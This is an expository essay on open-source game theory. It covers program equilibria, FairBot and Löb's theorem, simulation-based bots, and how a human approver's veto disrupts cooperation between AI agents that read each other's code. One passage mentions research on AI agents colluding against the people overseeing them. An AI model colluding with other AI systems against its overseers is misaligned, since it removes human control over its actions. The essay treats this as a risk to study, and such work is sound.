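# Human approval and cooperation between AI systems that can read each other's code

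## Programs that read each other, and the person who must approve

Open-source game theory studies agents that can read each other's code before they act. Its best-known result concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two parties would both gain by cooperating but each has a reason to betray the other. Programs that can read each other's code can overcome this problem by making their cooperation depend on what they find there. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, named the field and meant it to cover institutions as well as software, since a company can read another company's bylaws much as one program reads another's source code. Many AI systems, however, act only after a person has agreed, and a person has no source code to read. Requiring that person's approval may prevent the programs from cooperating, or it may protect a system from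 a counterpart that would exploit what it reads in the system's code.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma in numbers

Two players simultaneously choose, once, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses these payoffs in its calculations. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

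| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | -1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, -1 | 0, 0 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other player defects, it gets 0 by defecting and -1 by cooperating. Defection is better by 1 in both cases, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation. The same holds for the other player, so both defect and get 0 when they could each have had 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that this argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its choice alone. The game is played once, so there is no later round in which to punish a defector.

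With these particular numbers there is a shortcut. Cooperating costs a player 1 and hands the other player 3, whatever the other does. This makes the game a donation game, which *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment (2026)* describes as the special case of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost *c* to give the other player a larger benefit *b*. Here *b* is 3 and *c* is 1. So if a player cooperates with probability *p* and the other player with probability *q*, the first player's expected payoff is

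3*q* − *p*,

or three times the other's probability of cooperating minus its own. The four cells of the table check: 3 − 1 = 2, 0 − 1 = -1, 3 − 0 = 3, and 0. For most Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs the formula would also contain a term in the product *pq*, but here that term cancels, and the formula therefore holds even when the two choices are correlated.

The shortcut shows that a player's own cooperation, by itself, only lowers its payoff. Cooperating can benefit the player only if it raises *q*, the probability that the other player cooperates. A player who switches from certain defection to certain cooperation gains only if *q* rises by more than a third as a result. In the ordinary game *q* does not rise at all, because the other player cannot see the choice.

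### Submitting programs

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program reads the text of the other and outputs an action, cooperate or defect, and the players receive the payoffs of the two actions. The programs must be guaranteed to halt, since a program that runs forever outputs no action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Submitting programs lets players make conditional commitments, which are binding rules that make a player's own action depend on what the other side is shown to do or to have committed to.

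The idea has several inventors. Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 paper. Howard (1988) reached the same result independently in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and learned of McAfee's paper only shortly before his own went to print. Ariel Rubinstein discussed such games in a 1998 book on bounded rationality, and Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the term and the general theorem in *Program Equilibrium*.

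Howard took up an old argument for cooperating. Anatol Rapoport had suggested in 1966 that two perfectly rational players in the same position must reach the same decision, and that each should therefore cooperate. It is unclear whether this is a good argument about people. Howard replaced the people with programs, so that a player could check whether the other player was just like itself. He credited the idea to the game theorist Ken Binmore, who had proposed studying players with their code numbers written on their foreheads.

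An obvious program to write would simulate the other program and respond to the result. But if the other program does the same, each waits on the other and neither finishes. Howard's program, which he called MIRROR, avoids the regress because it never works out what the other program will do. It only compares texts:

*If the other program's code equals mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

A program can contain its own text to compare against, even though a text that contains itself seems to need infinite length. Howard showed how in plain English. The instructions tell the reader to check that the other text begins with the passage quoted at the end of the instructions, and that the rest is that same passage in quotation marks. The instructions then end by quoting the passage. The passage appears only twice, once as instructions and once as data, so the whole text is finite. A program is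 likewise both a set of instructions to run and a file that other programs can read, a double role that Tennenholtz traced back to John von Neumann's early work on computers.

Suppose both sides submit this identical-code program. The comparison succeeds on both sides, so both programs cooperate and each side gets 2. If only one side switches to a different program, the other side's comparison fails and its program defects. The switcher then gets 3 × 0 − *p*, which is at most 0 whatever the new program does. Since 0 is less than 2, neither side can gain by switching alone, and the pair is a program equilibrium.

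Howard also imagined a tournament in which five copies of MIRROR and five copies of a program that always defects each played every other program once. With payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, every MIRROR scored 13 and every defector 9, because the MIRRORs cooperated with each other and defected against the defectors.

One objection is that players running the same program may not be two players at all. Howard answered that the comparison need cover only the subroutine each program uses for this game, so the programs could differ in everything else. A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that an extra space in one line makes two programs different, so two designers who had the same intention but typed it differently would end up in mutual defection. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call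 such equilibria "extremely fragile". Much of the later literature replaces the comparison of texts with programs that prove facts about each other's behaviour or simulate each other in ways that are sure to stop.

Tennenholtz's general result is a folk theorem: any outcome that the players' strategies can produce is the outcome of some program equilibrium, provided each player gets at least the payoff the others could limit it to. The program that sustains the outcome lists the agreed action for each role and a punishment for any player whose program has a different text.

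In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can be held to a payoff of 0, because the other can always defect. Mutual cooperation gives both players more than 0, but so do much less equal outcomes. If one side always cooperates and the other cooperates only half the time, the first gets 3 × ½ − 1 = ½ and the second gets 3 − ½ = 2½. Both payoffs are above 0, so some pair of programs sustains this outcome too. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, since neither side gains by switching if both programs always defect. The theorem shows which outcomes programs can sustain, but not which one the designers will reach.

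### Three assumptions

The construction works only if the program that the other side reads is the one that runs, its output determines the action, and nobody can change it after the other side has read it.

These conditions are easy to overlook because the formal set-up builds them in. Critch and colleagues state the condition on reading outright. Their results hold where each institution sees the other's "true operating procedures". A firm that published the identical-code program but ran one that always defects would get a payoff of 3 from anyone who trusted the published code.

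Seeing a player's intention gives others little reason to expect the player to carry it out if the player could gain by ignoring it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of this problem suggests that players whose intentions are visible may do better if they can adopt irrevocable "action protocols" than if they always follow the intentions they form at the time of acting. Programs that read each other need to be permanent for the same reason, since a program that its owner could still edit after others had read it would be no better than a visible intention.

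The third link, between output and action, gets the least attention. Tennenholtz noted that the computer that runs the programs is not necessarily "the authority to execute the selected strategies"; it only determines which strategies the programs select. He then assumed, as is standard in such models, that the selected strategies are carried out. The distinction made no difference in his setting, but it is crucial when a person must approve the action, because that person may reject what the program selected.

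Programs that can read each other's source code are an idealization, because learned models are much harder to read than programs that people write by hand. Cooper and colleagues observe that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. Requiring a person's approval adds to this existing difficulty. Starting from perfectly readable programs is still useful, because whatever goes wrong between them when a person must approve is due to the person.

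### The manager's signature

Two manufacturers, A and B, each have a spare pallet of a part that the other is short of. A firm loses 1 by giving up its pallet and gains 3 by receiving the other's, so the payoffs are those in the table. Each firm has an AI purchasing agent that decides whether to release the pallet, and both agents run the identical-code program. At B, the agent's decision goes straight to the warehouse. At A, a manager must sign the release before the pallet can leave.

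The manager is the approver, the person who must consent before an AI system's chosen action takes effect, so A's agent only recommends an action. The program and its approver together form the joint system, and B cares about the joint system's final action. B's agent is the counterpart, the system that reads the other side and responds to it.

B's agent compares the two programs, finds them equal, and releases its pallet. A's agent makes the same comparison and recommends release, but the manager declines to sign, so firm A now has 3 and firm B has -1.

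No one deceived B about the code, since the program B's agent read is the one that ran. But the approver breaks the link between the program's output and the action. One could also say that the program and the approver form a joint system, and B read only the program. The comparison of the programs' texts was correct, but it did not compare the whole systems.

A further difficulty is that the manager may have no reason to sign. By the time the recommendation arrives, the manager's decision can no longer affect what B does, and signing lowers A's payoff by 1. The dominance argument therefore applies to the manager just as it did to the original player. A manager who cares only about A's payoff in this one exchange will refuse. If B's designers foresee this, they will submit a program that keeps the pallet, since a payoff of 0 is better than -1. The result is mutual defection, which both firms'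 agents were built to avoid.

This manager is an extreme case. A manager who signs every recommendation to cooperate leaves the equilibrium unchanged. Most real approvers presumably fall in between, and firms have good reason to use them, since a person may catch a wrong price or an illegal term that the agent missed. But B's agent cannot tell from A's code which kind of manager A has.

One of two rival claims here is that opacity weakens commitments. On this view, cooperation depends on legibility, meaning how much a counterpart can establish in advance about what the joint system will do, and an unreadable person at the end of the chain makes the system less legible. Models in which programs have only partial information about each other give this claim some support. Duclaux and colleagues varied how much the programs in a small library could learn about their opponents, and found that,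 with narrow exceptions, equilibria could sustain more cooperation as transparency rose. Their programs had no approvers, so the result applies to the manager only by analogy. They were also worried about a different problem, since the cooperation they modelled was collusion between AI agents against the people overseeing them. Anyone who shares that worry may welcome an approver who disrupts such collusion.

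The opposing claim is that opacity protects an agent from exploitation, because a counterpart that can read all of its code can also find its weaknesses. The simplest example is a program that cooperates with everyone, which gets -1 against any program that recognises it and defects. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives a subtler example. A country on the verge of war could avoid the fighting by letting foreign inspectors verify how strong its army is. But the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point, and an attack is worth the risk only if the rival knows which one it is. So the country may keep the inspectors out and end up in a war that openness could have prevented.

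A similar problem can arise with the pallets. Suppose A's code shows that its agent will accept any arrangement worth more than 0. B can then commit to the unequal outcome described earlier, in which A always releases its pallet and B does so half the time. A's agent will accept, getting ½ while B gets 2½. If A's manager might refuse such terms, and B cannot look up the manager's limit, B has some reason to offer better ones.

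A could in principle be both trusted and safe, because B could learn that the manager honours agreed swaps without learning how poor a swap the manager would accept.

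## Where the approver stands in the decision, and who has the last word

How much damage firm A's manager can do depends on when the manager decides and on what a refusal cancels. With an approver at A and none at B, the swap of pallets goes through five steps:

1. Each firm chooses a program.
2. The firms exchange programs, and each program reads the other.
3. Each program recommends an action.
4. A's manager accepts or refuses what A's program recommends.
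5. The actions take effect, and the firms receive their payoffs.

The standard theory has no fourth step. In Duclaux and colleagues' formal model, the payoffs depend directly on what the two programs output. When there is a manager at A, both firms' payoffs depend instead on how the manager responds to that output.

A manager who can only accept or refuse the releases that the agent recommends cannot release a pallet that the agent has decided to keep. So if the programs stay the same, adding the manager can make cooperation less frequent but never more frequent.

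### Three places for a person

Human approval in step 1, where somebody at each firm already has to choose the program, does not reduce legibility. Suppose A's manager approves the identical-code program before A submits it and has no say afterwards. B can still read everything that determines A's action, and the pair of programs is still an equilibrium. A company's bylaws can work the same way, if the board votes on them once and the company then follows them.

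The drawback is that the manager cannot react to anything that happens later. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how AI systems might bind themselves, describes this as a general weakness of automatic commitments. The essay notes that a simple mechanism can be easy for outsiders to understand but cannot adapt to events its designers did not foresee. Its example is nuclear deterrence, where details such as unusual weather have nearly caused mistaken launches.

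Approval of each action, at step 4, has the opposite strengths. The manager sees the actual terms of the swap and can catch a mistake. But when B's agent reads A's program, the manager has not yet made the decision that matters most to B, and the code doesn't determine it.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies the ways a computation can consult a human. In trivial monitoring, the person can only let the machine proceed or stop it. In an endpoint action, the machine hands over at the end and the person's answer becomes the output. In an involved interaction, the person and the machine pass the work back and forth. A route planner, for instance, could offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the whole journey with the driver.

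The manager who signs or declines a release falls under trivial monitoring in Chiodo and colleagues' classification, because stopping the machine does not count as an output. The label suits a study of how much a person contributes to a computation, and Chiodo and colleagues add that the power to stop a machine is still crucial for safety. In a game between two firms, however, stopping the release is an action with a payoff. Although trivial monitoring is the smallest role in the classification, a manager who declines the release undoes the commitment, so the pallet stays in A's warehouse and B gets -1 instead of 2.

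A firm can also require approval only above a limit. A's agent might release single pallets by itself but need the manager's signature for anything larger. If the limit is in the code, B's agent can work out in advance whether the manager will be involved. Single-pallet swaps are then as easy to read from the code as if A had no manager, and the problem remains only for larger swaps.

This works only if B can check what the limit measures, such as the number of pallets. Some systems instead pass a case to a person when the machine cannot handle it reliably. If A's agent makes that judgment from data B cannot see, B does not know which swaps the manager will review. Even with a clear limit, two agents could avoid review by splitting a swap of ten pallets into ten swaps of one. The commitment would still hold, but the manager would never see the deal that the limit was meant to catch.

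### What a refusal cancels

Suppose both agents recommend release. In the earlier case, the manager had a one-sided veto, because a refusal stopped only A's pallet while B's was already on its way. A refusal could instead cancel the whole deal, so that neither pallet moves. The table gives A's payoff in each case.

| | Manager signs | Manager refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **One-sided veto, B's pallet leaves** | 2 | 3 |
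| **One-sided veto, B's pallet stays** | -1 | 0 |
| **Whole-deal veto** | 2 | 0 |

A one-sided veto leaves the manager in the original dilemma. Refusing gives A a higher payoff whatever B does, so hiding B's action from the manager would not help. With a whole-deal veto, refusing lowers A's payoff by 2 because A also loses B's pallet. This removes the temptation to refuse, even for a manager who cares only about A's payoff in this one exchange.

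A one-sided refusal leaves B with -1, which is worse than never having dealt with A, but a whole-deal refusal leaves B with 0, so B's agent can agree to the swap without knowing anything about the manager. In practice, B might still lose a little, for example by turning away another customer while it waits.

Many treaties follow the whole-deal pattern. They take effect only when both countries have ratified them, so a country whose parliament votes no does not get the other country's concessions.

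The order of the steps can turn one kind of veto into the other. Suppose the manager must sign before B's pallet leaves, and B's program releases the pallet only if it detects a binding signature. If the manager refuses, B keeps its pallet too, so the manager again compares 0 with 2. This works because B's program makes the final move and cannot depart from its code.

If B also has a manager, who decides after A's pallet has left, that manager refuses, because refusing brings 3 and signing brings 2. A's manager can foresee this and will not sign either. Changing the order doesn't help, because whoever signs last has the same reason to refuse. But if either manager's refusal cancels the whole deal, signing is never worse than refusing. It brings 2 instead of 0 if the other manager signs, and both choices bring 0 if the other refuses. An escrow agent could enforce this rule by holding both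 pallets until both managers have signed.

A manager with a whole-deal veto still has one selfish reason to refuse a gain of 2: B might come back with a better offer. This is hard bargaining, but it does not leave B without its pallet.

### Unreadable and unwilling

A one-sided veto can ruin the swap in two ways that are easy to confuse. B may be unable to predict what the manager will do, or B may correctly predict that the manager will refuse. In the first case, even a manager who would always have signed may lose the swap, because B cannot find this out and plays safe. Evidence about the manager would solve that problem. But if the manager always reneges, any commitment that needs their signature is worthless, and more evidence would only make B surer that it should keep its pallet. That case needs a different incentive for the manager or a different way of deciding.

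The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines a case in which he is readable and unwilling to keep a promise. His car has broken down in a desert at midnight, and the only other driver could take him home. He promises her a large reward, which he can pay only once they arrive. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows that he will not pay. The driver can see this too, and she leaves him in the desert.

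Parfit argues that the stranded traveller cannot decide to keep his promise, even though that decision would get him home, because he cannot decide to do something that he knows he will not do. His transparency doesn't help him either, because the driver can see that he would break his word. He would have been better off if he were trustworthy.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) gives a later version of the story with numbers. The hitchhiker will die without a lift, a loss equivalent to $1,000,000, and the driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city. The driver detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. If she is equally accurate about honest promises, a hitchhiker who would pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. One who would not pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Because the stakes are so unequal, it is better to be someone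 who would pay even if the driver is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, makes the similar point that the problem matters even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces.

Suppose the hitchhiker is split into a program and an approver. The program makes the promise, and its code shows that it will pay on arrival. But the approver controls the bank card, so the program has to ask for permission at the cash machine. By then the rescue is over, and the approver sees a request to give away $1,000 for nothing and refuses. If the driver read only the program, she doesn't get her $1,000. If she could also foresee the refusal, she drives away and the hitchhiker dies, even though the program would have paid.

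### Choosing now or keeping to a plan

The approver at the cash machine reasons in line with causal decision theory, under which an agent should choose the action with the best effects and treat everything the action cannot affect as fixed. Paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. The main rival, evidential decision theory, recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. The result is the same here, because for someone already in the city, learning that they had paid $1,000 would only be bad news. Under both theories, the hitchhiker should have made a binding commitment to pay while still in the desert, if one was available.

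Under functional decision theory, which the 2017 paper proposes, the hitchhiker should pay even without any such device. The theory treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure and takes into account whatever else depends on that output. The paper compares this to two calculators working out 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other to show 7336, but anyone who sees the answer on one can be fairly sure of the answer on the other. Similarly, the driver's prediction depends on the hitchhiker's decision procedure, so a procedure that outputs "refuse" in the city also leads to a prediction of refusal in the desert. The hitchhiker therefore does what it would have been best to commit to in advance. Game theorists and philosophers also call such a choice updateless, because the agent keeps to the best plan even after learning that the rescue has taken place.

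The theory is incomplete. It requires an agent to consider what would follow if a fixed procedure gave an output other than the one it must give, and *Functional Decision Theory* concedes that no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists.

A related tradition in philosophy defends resolute choice, which means keeping to a plan that one has actually made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) attributes versions of this view to Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen. They argue that adopting a plan can change what it is rational to do later, even if it changes none of the payoffs. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle tests this view. A billionaire will pay someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness, and the money arrives before it is time to drink. Gauthier and McClennen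 hold that a person who did well to adopt the plan should go on to drink. The entry says that there is no widespread agreement with them, and some philosophers find the conclusion absurd.

Parfit took a position in between. On the self-interest theory he examined, it can be rational to make oneself trustworthy even though keeping one's word remains irrational whenever doing so is worse for oneself. Gauthier went further and held, as Parfit (2001) describes his view, that if it is in our interests to be trustworthy, it is also rational to act on that disposition even when doing so is worse for us. This dispute makes no difference to B, which needs a manager who will sign, whether signing is rational or usefully irrational.

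The difference between resolute and updateless choice matters more for A's manager. A resolute person keeps to a plan of their own, but the manager may never have made one, because somebody else chose A's program and the manager first hears of the swap when the request for a signature arrives. An updateless manager asks which rule for signing would have been best to adopt in advance, and can do this without having made a plan.

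Even then, the answer may be to refuse. The driver's decision depended on what she could tell about the hitchhiker. If B's agent reads only A's code and B has no way to predict the manager, the manager's rule does not affect B's decision. Cooperating benefits A only if it makes B sufficiently more likely to release its pallet, so a manager who cares only about A's payoff then has no reason to adopt a rule of signing. An approver may therefore become unwilling to sign because B cannot read them at all.

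### Whose decision rule governs

When a program and its approver reason differently, the joint system may follow either of them, depending on how they are connected. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) studies a related arrangement in which an agent chooses an action and an overseer then scores it. The agent tries to get the highest score, and both agent and overseer may each use causal or evidential decision theory.

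His main example is Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty otherwise. A second box contains $1,000. An evidential reasoner takes only the closed box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. A causal reasoner takes both, because the contents can no longer change.

If the overseer sees how much money the agent received, the agent's decision theory determines the outcome, because the score reflects only the money and the agent uses its own theory to pursue it. The overseer's decision theory determines the outcome if the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. The score then depends on what the overseer believes about that choice, and the agent picks whatever the overseer rates highest. Oesterheld proved this for every combination of the two theories.

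A's manager controls the outcome more directly than by scoring the agent. When the agent recommends release, the pallet leaves only if the manager's rule favours signing. Under this one-sided veto, an agent that reasons updatelessly and a manager who reasons causally together keep their pallet. The agent's rule decides the outcome only when it recommends keeping the pallet, since the manager cannot overrule that.

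The agent might also learn the manager's rule. If A trains it on which recommendations the manager signs, it will tend to recommend what the manager approves of. Under a one-sided veto, the agent of a manager who reasons causally would eventually recommend keeping the pallet. B could then at least discover the unwillingness to give up the pallet by reading the agent.

### Why a person might sign anyway

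All this assumes a manager who cares only about A's payoff from one swap, and few managers do. A manager who thinks breaking a promise is as bad as losing more than 1 from the payoff will sign, because refusing gives 3 and signing gives 2. Moral reasons can apply even where nobody could punish a breach. Liberman (2020) describes a traveller who takes money from people in a remote town, promises to repay them, and disappears. The traveller escapes the usual sanctions but is still obliged to repay the money.

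It is less clear that the manager has promised anything, because the agent made the commitment and the manager may regard it as a recommendation that anyone is free to decline. The moral reason is stronger if the manager also approved the program at step 1, knowing that B would rely on it.

Reputation can have a similar effect. Suppose that B stops trading with A for good after a single refusal. Refusing brings 3 now and nothing later, while signing brings 2 now and 2 in each later swap. Signing is better if, after every swap, the chance of another is greater than one third. But *Commitment and credibility* warns that good behaviour when the stakes are low reveals little about what an agent will do when they are high. A firm can also replace its manager, and the new one may care less about the old one's reputation.

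A could also appoint an approver whose incentives differ from its own, which economists call strategic delegation. For instance, A could pay its manager for every completed swap, so that refusing would cost the manager money. B would still need some assurance that A had set the pay this way and would not change it.

Managers may also have good reasons to refuse. On Bratman's account, a rational person keeps to a plan as long as there is no problem with it. Finding out that B's parts are faulty would be a problem, but finding out that B's pallet has already left would not, because the plan assumed that B would release it.

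A self-interested manager will respect this distinction only under a whole-deal veto. Let *x* be what B's pallet turns out to be worth to A, which was 3 in the original example. With a one-sided veto and B's pallet on its way, signing gives A *x* − 1 and refusing gives A *x*, so the manager refuses whether the parts are good or faulty. With a whole-deal veto, signing still gives A *x* − 1 but refusing gives A 0, so the manager refuses only if *x* is less than 1, which is exactly when the swap would leave A worse off.

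## What a veto does to programs that match, prove, simulate or interpret

The harm from the manager's veto also depends on how B's agent reads A's side. The agent can compare A's program with its own, prove what A's program will do, run A's program and copy the result, or have a language model interpret what A has written. All these methods were designed for programs that act on their own, so an approver causes trouble for each. We assume throughout that the veto is one-sided, since a refusal that cancelled the whole deal would leave B with 0 instead of -1. The veto rate, *v*, is the probability that the approver refuses a recommendation to cooperate.

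### Matching

The identical-code program takes no account of the manager, so its comparison succeeds even when *v* is 1.

Writing the approval step into the program does not help. If both programs contain an instruction to ask the manager before releasing a pallet, the texts still match, although "the manager" is a different person at each firm. The firms could add a description, such as "the manager signs 97 per cent of releases", but the comparison would then show only that both programs contain the same description, which may be true of only one manager.

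So a stray space can make this test fail, but replacing a cooperative manager with an obstructive one has no effect on it. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) were worried about the test's sensitivity to trivial differences in code. They compared a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques, and looked for a program that could work out whether another was worth cooperating with.

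### Proving

Their program, FairBot, follows a short rule:

*Search for a proof that the other program cooperates with this one. If there is one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

A proof here is a string of symbols that a simple program can check line by line. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can state facts about what a given program outputs. The original FairBot searches all possible proofs, which no real computer can do. Critch and colleagues study a version that stops at proofs of *k* characters. They call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot. A limit of a billion characters is ample, but the limit has to be large because ten characters are too few to prove even that a program which always defects will defect.

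FairBot is unexploitable, which means that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It cooperates only after finding a proof that the other program cooperates with it, and if the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, the other program does cooperate. Reading FairBot's code doesn't help an opponent exploit it, because the only way to make FairBot cooperate is to cooperate in a way that FairBot can verify.

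Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This result is harder to see, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems circular. Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members, and around 95 per cent guessed incorrectly that the search for a proof would run out and the programs would defect.

The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a proof system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S itself.

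If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this implication from the code of the two programs. Löb's theorem then guarantees a proof that both FairBots cooperate. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The theorem relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Let *S* be the sentence "If *S* is provable, then both FairBots cooperate."

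1. Suppose *S* had a proof. The system could check that proof, so it could also prove that *S* is provable. Together, the two would give a proof that both FairBots cooperate.
2. The FairBots act on any such proof. So if *S* is provable, both cooperate.
3. Step 2 ends with exactly the sentence *S*, so the first two steps amount to a proof of *S*.
4. *S* is therefore provable, and by step 2 both FairBots cooperate.

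The argument takes more care when the length of proofs is limited, but Critch and colleagues show that it still works if the limit is large enough.

The outcome depends on what the programs do by default. Critch and colleagues also examined the reverse rule, cooperating unless there is a proof that the other program defects. Two programs with this rule defect against each other, by the same argument with "defect" in place of "cooperate", even though the rule seems friendlier than FairBot's and never exploits anyone. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions using this rule should switch to FairBot's before they reveal their inner workings.

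Duclaux and colleagues solved an open problem by showing that when the demanding program meets the trusting one, the demanding program defects and the trusting program cooperates, getting the worst payoff. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns either program into the other. They built a proof system in which the same exchange turns every proof into another proof of equal length. The two programs' proof searches must therefore succeed together or fail together, and either way the programs take opposite actions. Because the demanding program is unexploitable, it must be the one that defects. Duclaux and colleagues checked this result, and the cooperation between two demanding programs, in the proof-checking language Lean.

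### When the proof has to cover a person

Suppose both firms run FairBot, and A's pallet leaves only if A's program recommends release and A's manager approves it. A's code does not determine the manager's decision.

This breaks Löb's argument at its second step, which needs the premise that a proof of mutual release would lead to mutual release. With a manager at A, such a proof would lead A's program to recommend release, but neither program would make the manager sign. A cleverer proof would not help, because A's code allows the manager to refuse. It is therefore false that A releases its pallet whatever the manager answers, and a sound system cannot prove a false statement.

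B's search therefore fails, and B keeps its pallet. A's program is looking for a proof that B will release its pallet. Since that is now false too, A's program finds no proof and recommends keeping A's pallet. Both firms get 0. A's manager might have approved the release but is never asked. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, says that programs can be transparent to one another in a way that humans cannot. In this example, a single human at one firm is enough to stop both programs from cooperating.

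A more forgiving variant of FairBot does no better. It cooperates if it can prove that the other side will cooperate if it does. If B's program found such a proof, it would release its pallet, and A would then have to release too, whatever the manager answered. But A won't release if the manager refuses, so no such proof exists.

B could instead prove only that A's program *recommends* release. Löb's theorem applies again, because recommendations depend only on code. Both programs then recommend release and B's pallet leaves, but A's manager can still refuse and take the payoff of 3. B's program no longer has the property that made FairBot attractive, because it can cooperate with a joint system that defects. Adding "A's manager will sign" to the axioms has the same effect. The proof succeeds, but it is only as reliable as the new axiom, and if the manager refuses, the proof system has proved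 a false statement.

Using probabilities partly solves this problem. Critch and colleagues describe a program that looks for a proof that the other side cooperates with probability at least *q* and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q*. When two copies meet, both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 94 per cent if *q* is 0.97.

This would suit a firm whose code blocks 3 per cent of releases at random, perhaps for inspection, because the code itself would set the figure. A manager's veto rate of 3 per cent is an estimate from past behaviour. B's program could use it as an assumption, but its proof would be wrong whenever the estimate was.

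Duclaux and colleagues adapted DupocBot to similar uncertainty. Their program is given a probability for each program it might be facing. It searches for a proof that each candidate will cooperate, adds up the probabilities of the candidates for which it finds one, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold. B could treat A's possible managers as the candidates, with one who always signs and another who never does. But unlike DupocBot, the adapted program can be exploited, because its actual opponent may be a candidate for which it found no proof.

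### Simulating

A program can run a neural network without being able to prove anything about it. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that runs the other program instead of proving things about it. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it runs the other program with its own code as the input and copies whatever the other program does. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld 2022) calls it the ε-grounded Fair Bot.

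When two of these grounded programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it. The chain ends because each program in it has a probability *e* of cooperating without simulating anything. With *e* = 0.1, the chain contains ten programs on average, counting the one that really acts. The last program cooperates and each program above it copies the one below, so both programs cooperate every time.

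Neither side gains by switching to another program. Suppose the other side cooperates with probability *p*. The grounded program then cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*p*, and the other side's payoff is

3[*e* + (1 − *e*)*p*] − *p* = 3*e* + (2 − 3*e*)*p*.

When *e* is less than 2/3, this rises with *p*, so the other side does best by always cooperating. Oesterheld gives the same limit for payoffs that are each 1 higher than these.

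Against a program that always defects, the grounded program still cooperates with probability *e*, so its expected payoff is −*e*. It therefore lacks FairBot's guarantee against exploitation, though the expected loss is small when *e* is small.

Oesterheld shows that the grounded program and FairBot cooperate with each other, although they work in very different ways. FairBot needs only the fact that the grounded program copies its opponent to prove that if FairBot cooperates, so will the other program. Löb's theorem then implies that both cooperate. He extends the result to the forgiving variant of FairBot and to a version of PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed to take advantage of programs that cooperate with everyone. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. With suitable settings, any two of these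 four kinds of program cooperate and form an equilibrium. The identical-code program is not compatible with any of them.

Simulation is harder with more than two players, because a program that simulates two others, each of which simulates two more, can set off an ever-growing tree of simulations. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers that determines how deep the simulations go. A simulated program that uses private random numbers produces a special symbol instead of an action, so that the others can punish it. If the simulation included an approver's decision, that decision would presumably look much like a private random number.

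### A veto at every level of the simulation

Now give both sides an approver with veto rate *v*, and suppose that the simulations include the approvers. Let *p* be the probability that a joint system finally cooperates. Its program recommends cooperation with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*p*, and the approver accepts with probability 1 − *v*. So

*p* = (1 − *v*)[*e* + (1 − *e*)*p*],

which gives

*p* = (1 − *v*)*e* / [1 − (1 − *v*)(1 − *e*)].

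The table shows what happens when each approver refuses only 3 per cent of recommendations to cooperate.

| *e* | Average length of chain | Final cooperation | Payoff to each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 24% | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 76% | 1.53 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 94% | 1.88 |

A veto rate of 3 per cent can thus destroy three quarters of the cooperation, because cooperation that starts at the bottom of the chain has to get past an approver at every level. If any approver refuses, the program above copies the refusal, and so does every program above that. A chain of exactly 100 levels has only about a 5 per cent chance of having no refusals. The average in the table is higher because many chains are much shorter.

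If only A has a manager, as in the pallet example, the damage is smaller. With *e* = 0.1, A releases its pallet 86 per cent of the time and B 87 per cent.

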